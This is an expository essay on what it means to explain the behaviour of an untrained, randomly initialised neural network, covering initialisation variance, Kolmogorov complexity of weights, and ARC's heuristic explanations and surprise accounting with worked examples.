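# Explaining the behaviour of a randomly initialised neural network

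## What is a randomly initialised network, and what counts as explaining it?

A randomly initialised neural network is one that has not yet been trained, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still have their random starting values. Like any neural network, it is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as scores for the labels "cat" and "dog". Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs suit some task. The untrained network has no task, but its weights already determine an output for every possible input, and repeating the calculation gives the same output.

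Interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and they mostly work on trained networks. An untrained network is a useful case for thinking about explanation because nobody designed its behaviour and no data shaped it. Whether there is anything to explain about it depends on which fact about the network we are considering and what we mean by explaining.

### The network and its weights

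The plainest design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define it, for a network with L hidden layers, as

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ) … )

Here x is the input, a list of n numbers, and each W is an n-by-n grid of weights. The number n is the width of the network and L is its depth. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. It then applies the activation function, φ, and passes on the result. One common choice of φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Without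 a nonlinear function like these at each layer, the whole network would be equivalent to a single grid of weights. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation, but Wu and colleagues leave biases out of their definition.

To initialise the network, a program draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. That leaves one thing to choose, the variance, which here is the average squared size of a weight. For ReLU networks the usual value is 2/n, and the argument for it comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. A pre-activation is a sum of n products of a weight and an incoming number. Since the weights have mean zero and do not depend on the incoming numbers, the variance of the sum is n times the variance of a weight times the average square of an incoming number. Each incoming number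 is itself the ReLU of a pre-activation one layer back. Those earlier pre-activations fall evenly on both sides of zero, and the ReLU wipes out the negative half, so the average square of what comes through is half the earlier variance. From one layer to the next, then, the variance changes by the factor

½ × n × (variance of a weight),

and this factor equals 1 exactly when the variance of a weight is 2/n.

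A factor other than 1 compounds with depth. An older rule, derived for linear activation functions, sets the weights' variance to 1/n. In a ReLU network this halves the signal's variance at every layer, so less than a billionth of it remains after thirty layers. He and colleagues tried both rules on image classifiers. Both 22-layer networks learned, though the one using 2/n began to improve sooner. The 30-layer network using 1/n did not learn at all. Luther and Seung (2019) recount in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* that 1/n remains the standard choice for tanh, which is nearly linear close to zero. The derivation by He and colleagues assumes that the numbers entering a layer are independent of one another. Nguyen (2021) calls the derivation heuristic in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* and supplies a proof.

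A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and a single output. With n = 2 the variance 2/n is 1, so the weights are draws from the standard bell curve. Suppose that the draws give the first hidden unit the weights 0.5 and −1.2, the second hidden unit 0.8 and 0.3, and the output 1.1 and −0.7. For the input (1, 1):

- the first hidden unit has pre-activation 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0;
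- the second has 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which passes unchanged;
- the output is 1.1 × 0 − 0.7 × 1.1 = −0.77.

The same arithmetic gives the output for every other input whose entries are 1 or −1.

| Input | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.1 | −0.77 |
| (1, −1) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.77 |

### Random functions, and two kinds of average

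A network with random weights differs from a random function. A random function's output on each input is drawn separately, independent of its output on every other input. A random yes-or-no function of eight bits, for example, is a table of 256 coin tosses, and knowing 255 of the entries doesn't help anyone guess the last. The small network uses the same six weights for every input, so its outputs are related. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, so since (1, 1) gives −0.77, (2, 2) must give −1.54.

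"The average output" has two meanings, because both the weights and the inputs can vary. An average over weights fixes the input and covers all the networks that random initialisation could have produced. For the input (1, 1), the average output of two-unit networks like the one above is 0, because every set of output weights is exactly as likely as the same set with the signs reversed. An average over inputs fixes the network. For the weights above and the four inputs in the table, this average is 0.38. Wu and colleagues use terms from statistical physics, calling the average over inputs of a particular network "quenched" and the average over weights "annealed". They point out that most deep learning theory deals with the annealed kind.

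A statement can be true of the typical random network and still give very little information about how a given network treats its inputs. The rule of variance 2/n keeps the total variance of the pre-activations constant from layer to layer, but that total combines variation between networks with variation between inputs. Luther and Seung separated the two. In a very wide ReLU network with independent, standardised inputs, all of the variance in the first layer's pre-activations comes from differences between inputs. After one ReLU and the next layer of weights, that share falls to about 68 per cent, and the rest is an offset that differs between units but stays the same for every input. The share keeps shrinking towards zero, though more slowly than exponentially. Deep in such a network, almost every input therefore produces nearly the same pre-activations, even though the variance over weights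 and inputs together is unchanged. Luther and Seung also ran 100 random inputs through random 50-layer networks with widths from 30 to 3,000. They found the effect in all of them, but it was weaker in the narrow networks and moved closer to the formula for very wide networks as the width grew.

### What one can ask about

Here, a behaviour is any stated fact about a network's outputs. It can be a single output, such as the small network's −0.77 for (1, 1). It can be the full input-output table, which has four rows for the small network's two yes-or-no inputs, 256 for eight such inputs, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, far too many to write down. Or it can be a summary statistic, a single number or yes-or-no fact that summarises the table, such as the average of 0.38.

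Most questions people ask about large networks concern summaries of their behaviour over many inputs. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, gives the example of a language model treating the words "happy" and "smile" as correlated. Wu and colleagues at ARC studied the average output of one particular random MLP over Gaussian inputs. One pass through the network computes any single output, but an exact average over all inputs is usually out of reach, so one has to estimate it by running samples or by reasoning from the weights.

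### Three senses of "explain"

The arithmetic for (1, 1) explains the output −0.77 in one valid sense, since it derives the number from the weights. Every output of every network has such a derivation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this makes interpretability an odd science, because its practitioners know every weight, can compute any output and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still do not understand the system. They compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Their complaint concerns trained networks, where we might suspect there is more to find. But the derivation also takes the weights as given, and a person who wonders why the network returns −0.77 may want to know where those six numbers came from.

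A second sense ties explanation to brevity. On the view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosophy of science, understanding a body of data means having found regularities in it that allow a shorter description, from which one could reproduce the data or predict more of it. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. On this view, data with no such regularities can't be understood. For a network, one has to specify what the description should be shorter than. The weights are far more compact than a table of 10³⁰ rows, but a list of independent random draws can hardly ever be compressed much further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count only compressions that help someone understand, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but isn't obviously easier to understand.

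In the remaining sense, an explanation is a reason why something happened when one had reason to expect something else. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the examples of simulated billiard balls that gather towards one side of the table when they should spread evenly, and a search algorithm that should succeed 1 per cent of the time but succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Asking for this kind of explanation makes sense only if one has an expectation, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a default of assuming no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and revising the estimate when somebody points out more. For example, nobody has proved that one in ten of the decimal digits of π is a zero, but if one treats the digits as random, one in ten is the best guess, and a count close to that would need no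 explanation.

Something can be an explanation in one of these senses but not in another. ARC describes a haphazard-looking circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Running the circuit on every combination proves this but doesn't show why it is true. A reason can also be long. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, ARC estimates that the rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, while the reason for some regularity in the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. The reasons ARC looks for in neural networks may be as large as the network itself and need not be readable by humans, so ARC demands less of an explanation than most interpretability researchers do.

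### Surprise in bits

We can measure how much a fact needs explaining by how surprising it is. Its surprise, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability under our current explanation. A fair coin lands heads with probability ½, so one head carries 1 bit of surprise. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1,024 and carry 10 bits. If the coin turns out to favour heads three times in four, the same ten heads carry only about 4.2 bits, and if it has heads on both sides, they carry none. For the circuit of logic gates, if each output was equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, the fact that all 256 are TRUE carries 256 bits.

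But improbability alone does not show that a reason exists. Any particular sequence of ten tosses, however jumbled, also has probability 1/1,024 and carries 10 bits of surprise, yet nobody would suspect a trick coin because of it. Specifying a trick that produced exactly that sequence would take about as many bits as the trick saved, so ARC counts the bits in an explanation as well as the surprise it leaves over. The surprise also depends on which fact about the tosses one states. Getting five heads in ten tosses has a probability of about one in four, or 2 bits of surprise, although the sequence itself carries 10. The full table of a random network is like the jumbled sequence. It is extremely improbable as a whole, but many of its summaries are about what one would have guessed.

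The networks that Wu and colleagues tested include random ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, each with 327,680 weights. These weights specify the network completely, which a much shorter list could not do, and every output can be derived from them. Yet ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that, to predict a random MLP's average output, an estimator needs so little information about its structure that the explanation "might as well be empty". The puzzle is how a network can take hundreds of thousands of numbers to specify and still seem to have nothing that needs explaining.

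## Do the weights already explain everything the network does?

There is a good case that they do. A network only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed activation function, so its weights and input determine its output. The weights therefore also determine summaries of the outputs, such as their average over all inputs. Neuroscientists rarely have such complete information about a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that when a brain recording makes no sense, researchers can blame an input from a region they did not record or a change in the animal's behavioural state. With an artificial network, they can observe every connection and unit at once, so those explanations are not available.

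*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network when we already know all its connections, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history. Such complete access has not made artificial networks easy to explain, so Lindsay warns that better recordings may not be enough to explain the brain either, and that the methods of analysis may be at fault.

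### What a derivation leaves out

The small network with two hidden units returns −0.77 for the input (1, 1). The ReLU sets the first hidden unit's value to 0, so that unit's output weight of 1.1 could have been any number without changing the result. The unit's two input weights could also have been different, as long as its pre-activation stayed below zero. The derivation of −0.77 includes these three weights along with the three that mattered. To find out which changes would have altered the result, one has to vary the weights or inputs and redo the arithmetic.

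For a network this small, a more general account is short enough to write down. Call the two inputs a and b. The first hidden unit is on, meaning that it passes on a positive number, when 0.5a − 1.2b is positive. The second is on when 0.8a + 0.3b is positive. The output is then:

- −0.01a − 1.53b when both units are on;
- 0.55a − 1.32b when only the first is on;
- −0.56a − 0.21b when only the second is on;
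- 0 when both are off.

These formulas cover every pair of inputs, whereas the derivation of −0.77 covers only one. They also show that the first input has almost no effect when both hidden units are on, which is hard to see from the six weights. The effect is small because the input reaches the output by two routes whose strengths, 0.55 and −0.56, nearly cancel.

Nobody could write out such a list for the networks of width 256 that Wu and colleagues tested. In the first hidden layer alone, each of the 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of units being on or off occurs for some input. The other three layers divide these cases further.

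People who think the weights explain everything are right that the weights determine all of this, and that we need no further information to calculate it. But when nobody can do the calculation, such as an exact average over all of a large network's inputs, knowing that the weights determine the answer doesn't help anyone understand it.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing machine: the goal of its computation, the algorithm that achieves that goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that what we already know about a network belongs to the implementation level, and that interpretability researchers want to understand the other two. They expect this to be possible for trained networks, because internal structure forms as a network learns to generalise. A random network has no task, and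 it may have no algorithm beyond the multiplications and additions that its weights specify.

### The recipe and the weight file

Some researchers would stop looking for a summary of the computation even in trained networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reports their proposal to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, and to treat its particular computations as consequences of these three. This description can fit into a hundred lines of code, while the trained network may have millions of weights. On this view, the description is the part a person can understand, and adding the weights makes the account complete.

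In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, Lindsay replies that a more compact description of the computation itself still seems possible. Only certain sets of weights let a network do well at a real task, and these may share properties that researchers could identify. The training recipe is also less compact than it looks, because it depends on a dataset, which may be a huge collection of images. Nothing guarantees a satisfying description of every trained network, but Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect a description shorter than a list of all the network's weights and activity values.

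Both replies concern trained networks and are unconvincing for random ones. Nobody selected a random network's weights for doing well at anything, so there is no reason to expect those weights to share useful properties. Its recipe is just an architecture and a rule for drawing the weights, with no dataset. One can drop the activity values from Lindsay's list, since the weights and the input determine them, but the weights are almost impossible to compress.

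The recipe alone explains what nearly all networks made from it have in common, such as the steady variance that the 2/n rule produces from layer to layer. To explain how one random network differs from another, we also need the weight file, which is much longer than the recipe.

### Why random weights are incompressible

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how far one can compress a string of bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Switching to a different programming language changes this length by at most a constant, however long the string is. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short loop prints it.

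Most strings have no such shortcut, and one can prove this by counting. A description is itself a string of bits, and each description can stand for only one string. There is one description of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the number of descriptions shorter than m bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1.

To shorten a string of N bits by more than k bits, we need a description shorter than N − k bits. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ such descriptions but 2ᴺ strings of N bits, so less than a 2⁻ᵏ share of the strings can be shortened by more than k bits. Of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, at most 31 have descriptions shorter than five bits. At any length, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The argument applies to every lossless compression method.

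The count treats all strings as equally likely, but a Gaussian draw is more likely to produce weights close to zero. To see the effect of unequal probabilities, consider a coin that lands heads three times in four. Each toss carries about 0.81 bits of information on average, so a good code can record 1,000 tosses in about 811 bits, and hardly any such sequences can be recorded in far fewer.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give the general version. Suppose that we draw a string x from a probability distribution P. Someone who knows P can always describe x in about as many bits as its surprise, −log₂ P(x). The amount that a cleverer description could save is the randomness deficiency of x,

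d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given P. Up to a constant factor, the average of 2ᵈ over draws from P is at most 1. A draw with a deficiency above c contributes more than 2ᶜ to that average, so the probability of such a draw can't exceed about 2⁻ᶜ. This covers Gaussian weights once we round them to a fixed number of digits.

The result is about probability, so nobody can use it to prove that a particular weight file is incompressible. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If a compression program shortens a file, the file was compressible, but if it fails, a better program might still succeed.

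### The size of one network's description

Simple arithmetic, rather than any published measurement, shows what this means for one of the 256-wide ReLU networks that Wu and colleagues tested. Its 327,680 weights form five grids of 256 × 256. With the usual variance of 2/256, each weight has a standard deviation σ of about 0.088. If we round the weights to steps of 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, the average surprise of one weight is

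log₂(σ√(2πe)) + 12 ≈ 10.5 bits.

The whole network then takes about 3.5 million bits, or 430 kilobytes. Halving the rounding step would add one bit per weight, so the total depends on how precisely we record the weights. A file that stored every weight in 16 bits would be about 50% larger. A compression program could remove the excess by giving shorter codes to the more common values near zero, but it could remove almost nothing more. The probability that a random draw of weights could be compressed by a further 100 bits is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

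A small part of this information does not affect the network's function. In the small network, we could swap the first and second hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing any output. A layer of 256 hidden units has 256! possible orderings (256 × 255 × 254 × … × 1). An encoder that only has to preserve the function can put the units in a standard order and save log₂(256!), or about 1,684 bits, per hidden layer. Over four hidden layers, this saves about 6,700 bits, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

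In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights that enter a hidden unit and halving all those that leave it doesn't change the function, so one number per hidden unit is also redundant. That saves 1,024 of the 327,680 numbers, or roughly another 0.3 per cent. A description that only had to reproduce the outputs approximately might be much shorter, but the counting argument doesn't show whether it would be, because it concerns the weights and not the function they compute.

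### Weights that come from a seed

In practice, computers usually draw weights with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the generator, the seed and the architecture can rebuild all 327,680 weights exactly. With a 64-bit seed, the full description might take a few thousand bits, about a thousandth of what the counting argument led us to expect. The decimal digits of π, an example that Grünwald and Vitányi use, also look random although a short program can print them.

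This does not contradict the proof, because a generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different lists of weights, a tiny share of the lists that true Gaussian draws could produce. But the weight files researchers actually use are therefore often highly compressible.

The seed determines the weights, but knowing it doesn't help us understand what the network does with them. To get an output from the seed, we have to rebuild the weights and then run the network as before, which only adds a step to the derivation. Seeds 41 and 42 give unrelated weights, so studying one network would not help us predict how the other differs from the average.

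We can also imagine replacing the seeded weights with truly random ones. The designers of a good generator try to make its output indistinguishable from true randomness in any practical test, so statistics such as the average output should behave the same way for both kinds of network. If a seeded network's average output is close to the typical value, that must be because of something it shares with other random networks, not because of its particular seed.

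Counting bits leads to the same conclusion, provided we say which fact needs explaining. If the fact is the exact list of weights, the generator and seed take a few thousand bits to describe and remove about 3.5 million bits of surprise, and they are the reason the list is what it is. But an average output carries perhaps one or two bits of surprise if it is close to what anyone would have guessed, so an explanation thousands of bits long is far longer than the surprise it could remove.

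The seed matters for ARC's proposal about finding explanations. ARC's intuition is that if a network has structure that would make an estimate of its average output inaccurate, then understanding that structure should allow a shorter description from which the network can be rebuilt quickly. Even if that is right, the existence of such a description doesn't imply that the network has such structure. The generator and seed are a short description from which we can quickly rebuild the network, but they give us no reason to think that an estimate for typical random weights would be inaccurate.

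### Separating pattern from accident

A single figure for the length of the shortest description can't distinguish an intricate design from noise. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) makes this criticism of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds together the bits that come from structure and those that come from irreducible randomness. Kolmogorov himself proposed a way to separate them in 1973. As Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, describes it, the description of a string x has two parts. The first is a model, a set D of strings that includes x. The second picks out x from the other members of D, which takes about log₂|D| bits, where |D| is the number of strings in the set. The Kolmogorov structure function shows how small the second part can be for each length allowed to the first:

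h(α) = the smallest log₂|D| among sets D that contain x and have complexity at most α.

Vereshchagin and Shen use examples like a string of 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros. If the model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings, we need another 2,000 bits to pick out our string. If the model is the set of 2,000-bit strings whose second half is all zeros, its description is slightly longer, but we need only 1,000 bits to pick out the string. Writing the first ten random bits into the model would add ten bits to the model and save ten bits in picking out the string, so the total would not change. It therefore makes sense to stop at the shortest model that minimises the total. The length of that model is called the sophistication of the string.

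Vitányi's example in *Meaningful Information* is a record of planetary observations. The law of gravity and the settings of the observations belong to the first part, and the measurement errors belong to the second. For a long run of fair coin tosses, the first part contains almost nothing. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an early definition of sophistication under which the description of a random string's structure is likewise "empty", although the string's complexity is high.

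Here are three ways to divide the description of the 256-wide network, where a probability distribution can replace a set. The figures are rough estimates in bits.

| First part: the model | Length of first part | Length of second part |
|---|---|---|
| This exact list of weights | 3.5 million | 0 |
| 327,680 independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n, rounded | a few hundred | 3.5 million |
| The output of a particular generator, if one was used | a few thousand | 64 |

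The first row, which corresponds to the claim that the weights explain everything, treats the whole weight file as the model. The file fits itself perfectly, but this doesn't show that we have found a pattern, because, as Vitányi observes, every object is typical of the set that contains only that object. The second row's description is at most a few hundred bits longer in total, and its model is tiny. The network is complex because it takes millions of bits to specify which draw occurred, but it is unsophisticated because its only pattern is "Gaussian, variance 2/n". If one grid of weights were a copy of another, a short addition to the model would save about 690,000 bits, and we would have found real structure.

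The third row beats both on total length, so the generator would count as the network's pattern unless we limited the permitted models. Epstein gives a more general reason for limits. He shows that strings with little information about the halting problem (the problem of deciding which programs eventually stop) all have what he calls flat structure functions, and he argues that two-part descriptions therefore need restrictions on their models. Without restrictions, a short first part might not distinguish random weights from trained ones. A natural restriction here is to allow only patterns that a practical test of the weights could detect, which excludes a good generator but keeps the Gaussian distribution and the copied grid. The amount of pattern in the weights thus depends partly on which patterns we allow.

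Vereshchagin and Shen show that random initialisation is extremely unlikely to produce weights with complicated structure that no short model captures. Strings with no good short model do exist, but the distribution the weights are drawn from is itself a short model, and the chance that the drawn weights have a randomness deficiency of more than c bits under it is at most about 2⁻ᶜ.

The long second part still affects what the network does. ARC illustrates the division with a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs but depends only on the first ten, and that happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. In ARC's view, an explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter but leave out the 49 per cent figure, which is accidental and can be found only by trying the combinations. In a random MLP, every input feeds every unit of the first layer, so there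 is no small group of inputs to single out. Nearly all of the MLP's 3.5 million bits are like the 49 per cent figure, in that they affect the outputs but follow no pattern that an explanation could describe.

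## Which behaviours of a random network need an explanation?

Whether a behaviour needs an explanation depends on what we expected. By default, ARC expects no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and it calls an estimate made on this basis a heuristic explanation. A newly noticed pattern can overturn such an explanation, but not a valid proof.

### Why proof is too strict

The obvious alternative is to prove things about the network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried this on a small trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models). They wrote several proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. Such proofs can range from a very long one that checks every input and gives the exact accuracy to a very short but useless one that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's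 structure gave better guarantees for the same length. ARC supported the work but concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to assume the worst about every possible interaction between the parts of a network, even interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question.

Suppose 256 hidden units each contribute an error of size 1 and unknown sign. A proof that can't rule out all the signs agreeing must allow for a total error of 256. If we treat the signs as independent, the typical total is √256 = 16.

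The signs in a random network probably do not agree, but proving this would require proving that some structure is absent, which mathematicians can rarely do. Examples include the digits of π, mentioned earlier, and the unproved Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Cryptographic hash functions, short programs that scramble their input until the output looks random, present the same difficulty. In each case an informal argument that treats the numbers as random gives a convincing answer, and a heuristic explanation is allowed to use such arguments.

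Interpretability researchers already reason like this. If they find weights through which one curve detector excites another in a later layer, they assume that no third unit cancels the effect unless someone finds one. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformer, approximating the errors that the proofs had to bound. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees, although this was a single small network trained on a simple task.

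The default also limits what we can infer from examples. An ARC researcher, writing in 2026, illustrates this by asking what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and the starting estimate of the average score is 0. If we factorise 1,000 of the numbers and their scores add up to −40, someone who treats them as a representative sample will estimate an average of −0.04. Someone who assumes no structure will instead estimate −40/2³⁰, because on that assumption the 1,000 scores are no evidence about the others, whose expected score is still 0.

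The ARC researcher grants that this estimate could be terrible, since nobody has proved that the scores are independent. If they are not, he expects there is an argument for why, which we could use to correct the estimate. This is a version of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting:

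total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation is the number of bits needed to specify what had to be true, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to fit. Surprise and length are both measured in bits, so adding detail to an explanation is worthwhile only if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the length.

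ARC demonstrates the method on the circuit mentioned earlier, which has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its AND gates output TRUE when both incoming values are TRUE, its OR gates output TRUE when at least one is, and its NOT gates reverse a value. The top and bottom halves each reduce the same eight inputs to a single value through seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two values. In the table, each row after the first adds one observation to those above it.

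| Observation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 256 bits in the first row come from the first section. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

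The two halves have 15 pairs of matching places where a NOT gate could go. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one of the two places has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both places have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to state, and it means that the two halves start from exactly opposite values, a correlation of −1. If each gate were independently chosen to be AND or OR at random, two matching gates would be of different types half the time, which preserves the opposition, and of the same type half the time, which removes it. The correlation would therefore halve at each of the three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both of the final gate's inputs are FALSE drops from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219, and the chance of a TRUE output rises to about 0.781.

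This reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the last observation builds on it. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which say for instance that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two outputs must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

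We could also list the whole circuit, which has 15 AND or OR gates and 30 places for a NOT gate. Counted the same way, the list takes 45 bits and leaves no surprise, because anyone can run the circuit from it. This is like explaining a network by listing its weights, and it gives a better total than noting only the final OR gate. But 22 of the 45 bits describe the top half, which could have been different without changing the result, and the 23-bit explanation leaves those bits out.

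ARC decides when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation, meaning design or selection, that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC made this circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it into the bottom half in negated form, and joining the halves with an OR gate. That construction fixed 23 binary choices (seven gates, 15 matches between NOT places, and the final gate), so, barring a fluke, there is no better explanation to find.

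### Chance and selection

Nobody optimises a randomly initialised network, so by this test its behaviour should need little explanation. Some surprise can still arise by chance. If the 256 outputs of another eight-input circuit are like fair coin tosses, the expected number of TRUE outputs is 128, with a standard deviation of √256 / 2 = 8.

If the circuit gives 131 TRUE outputs, the count is 0.4 standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of a count at least this high is about 38 per cent, which is 1.4 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes more than 1.4 bits to state would add more bits than it removed. A count of 160 is four standard deviations above the expected number, and the probability of at least 160 is about one in 26,000, or about 15 bits of surprise. An explanation of that count would be worth having if it took 5 bits to state, but not if it took 20.

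The calculation assumes that we chose to count TRUE outputs before looking at the circuit. A researcher might instead measure 10,000 properties, such as how many outputs are TRUE when the first input is TRUE, or how often similar inputs give the same output, and report only the oddest. If the properties were independent, the chance of finding at least one as odd as a count of 160 would be nearly one in three. Specifying one property out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13, bits, so the choice of property accounts for about 13 of the 15 bits of surprise. What remains is no more surprising than the count of 131.

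The complete table of outputs carries 256 bits, whatever the outputs are. Using the table as its own explanation takes 256 bits and leaves none unexplained. Listing only the first 100 outputs takes 100 bits and leaves 156 unexplained, so the total is 256 either way. The circuit that always outputs TRUE also started at 256 bits, but its wiring allowed an explanation that reduced the total to 23. Without structure to use, the total stays at 256. ARC says a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total, and the same applies here.

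### Explaining some facts and computing others

The previous section described a circuit that has 100 inputs but depends on only ten of them, and that outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. If all its 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, a share of 49 per cent would be about 20 trillion standard deviations below one half. Once we know which ten inputs matter, there are only 1,024 separate outputs to consider. The standard deviation of the share is then 1.6 percentage points, so 49 per cent is just 0.6 standard deviations below one half. Specifying ten inputs out of 100 takes about 44 bits, and it reduces an enormous deviation to one that ordinary chance explains.

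ARC (2025) therefore puts only the dependence on ten inputs into the explanation string, the advice that tells an estimator about a network's structure. If the estimator has time to run only 512 of the 1,024 combinations of those inputs, it should count the results for those and assume the rest split evenly. ARC expects this to be more accurate than random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given the right structure, an estimator that reasons from the network can always do at least as well as sampling.

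ARC's rule about leaving out accidental facts has an exception for odd facts that result from how training chose the network. ARC imagines a training program that tries many random sets of weights until it finds an unlucky one, meaning that the network's average output is by chance much larger than its structure would suggest. Anyone who watched the program run would know that the network was unlucky, but could not give a short argument for this that someone else could check. ARC would still let the explanation string include this fact, and the estimator would have to use it without verifying it.

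Selecting a circuit or network accounts for bits of surprise in the same way as selecting a property. If a program draws 10,000 unstructured circuits with eight inputs and keeps the one with the most TRUE outputs, that circuit will typically have just under 160. The search explains most of the surprise, but studying the circuit would not reveal that there had been a search. The same applies when a researcher initialises a network from 1,000 seeds and publishes the strangest result. The choice of seed accounts for about 10 bits.

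ARC considered requiring that the estimator be able to verify the contents of the explanation string. The estimator would then need enough extra computing time to offset the selection that went into the network, and ARC doubts that this would be practical. So a heuristic explanation may depend on a network's history as well as its weights. The history adds nothing to the explanation if the network was initialised once and kept regardless of its behaviour.

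### Where the probabilities come from

Critics of surprise accounting have asked why noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as exactly 1 bit of surprise. This figure depends on the assumption that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal probability. Two-input gates can compute 16 functions, and if all 16 had been equally likely, the surprise would have been 4 bits. ARC calls the set of alternatives the reference class. It accepts that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal theory, and it has not resolved the problem.

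The choice of how many bits to count for each part of an explanation matters most when two explanations have similar totals. Counting a slightly different number of bits for the pattern of NOT gates would reverse the order of the totals 107.25 and 107.17. But no plausible choice would make the full explanation, at 23 bits, as long as either of them.

This objection is weaker for a randomly initialised network, because the initialisation rule specifies the possible weights and their probabilities. The rule doesn't directly give us the probability of a behaviour, so we have to derive it, and we could go wrong by assuming that the outputs are independent. For example, doubling both inputs to the small ReLU network from the first section always doubles its output, which would be extremely unlikely if the outputs were independent. It happens because the network has no biases and the ReLU of twice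 a number is twice the ReLU of that number. This behaviour needs an explanation, and this short one holds whatever weights the program drew.

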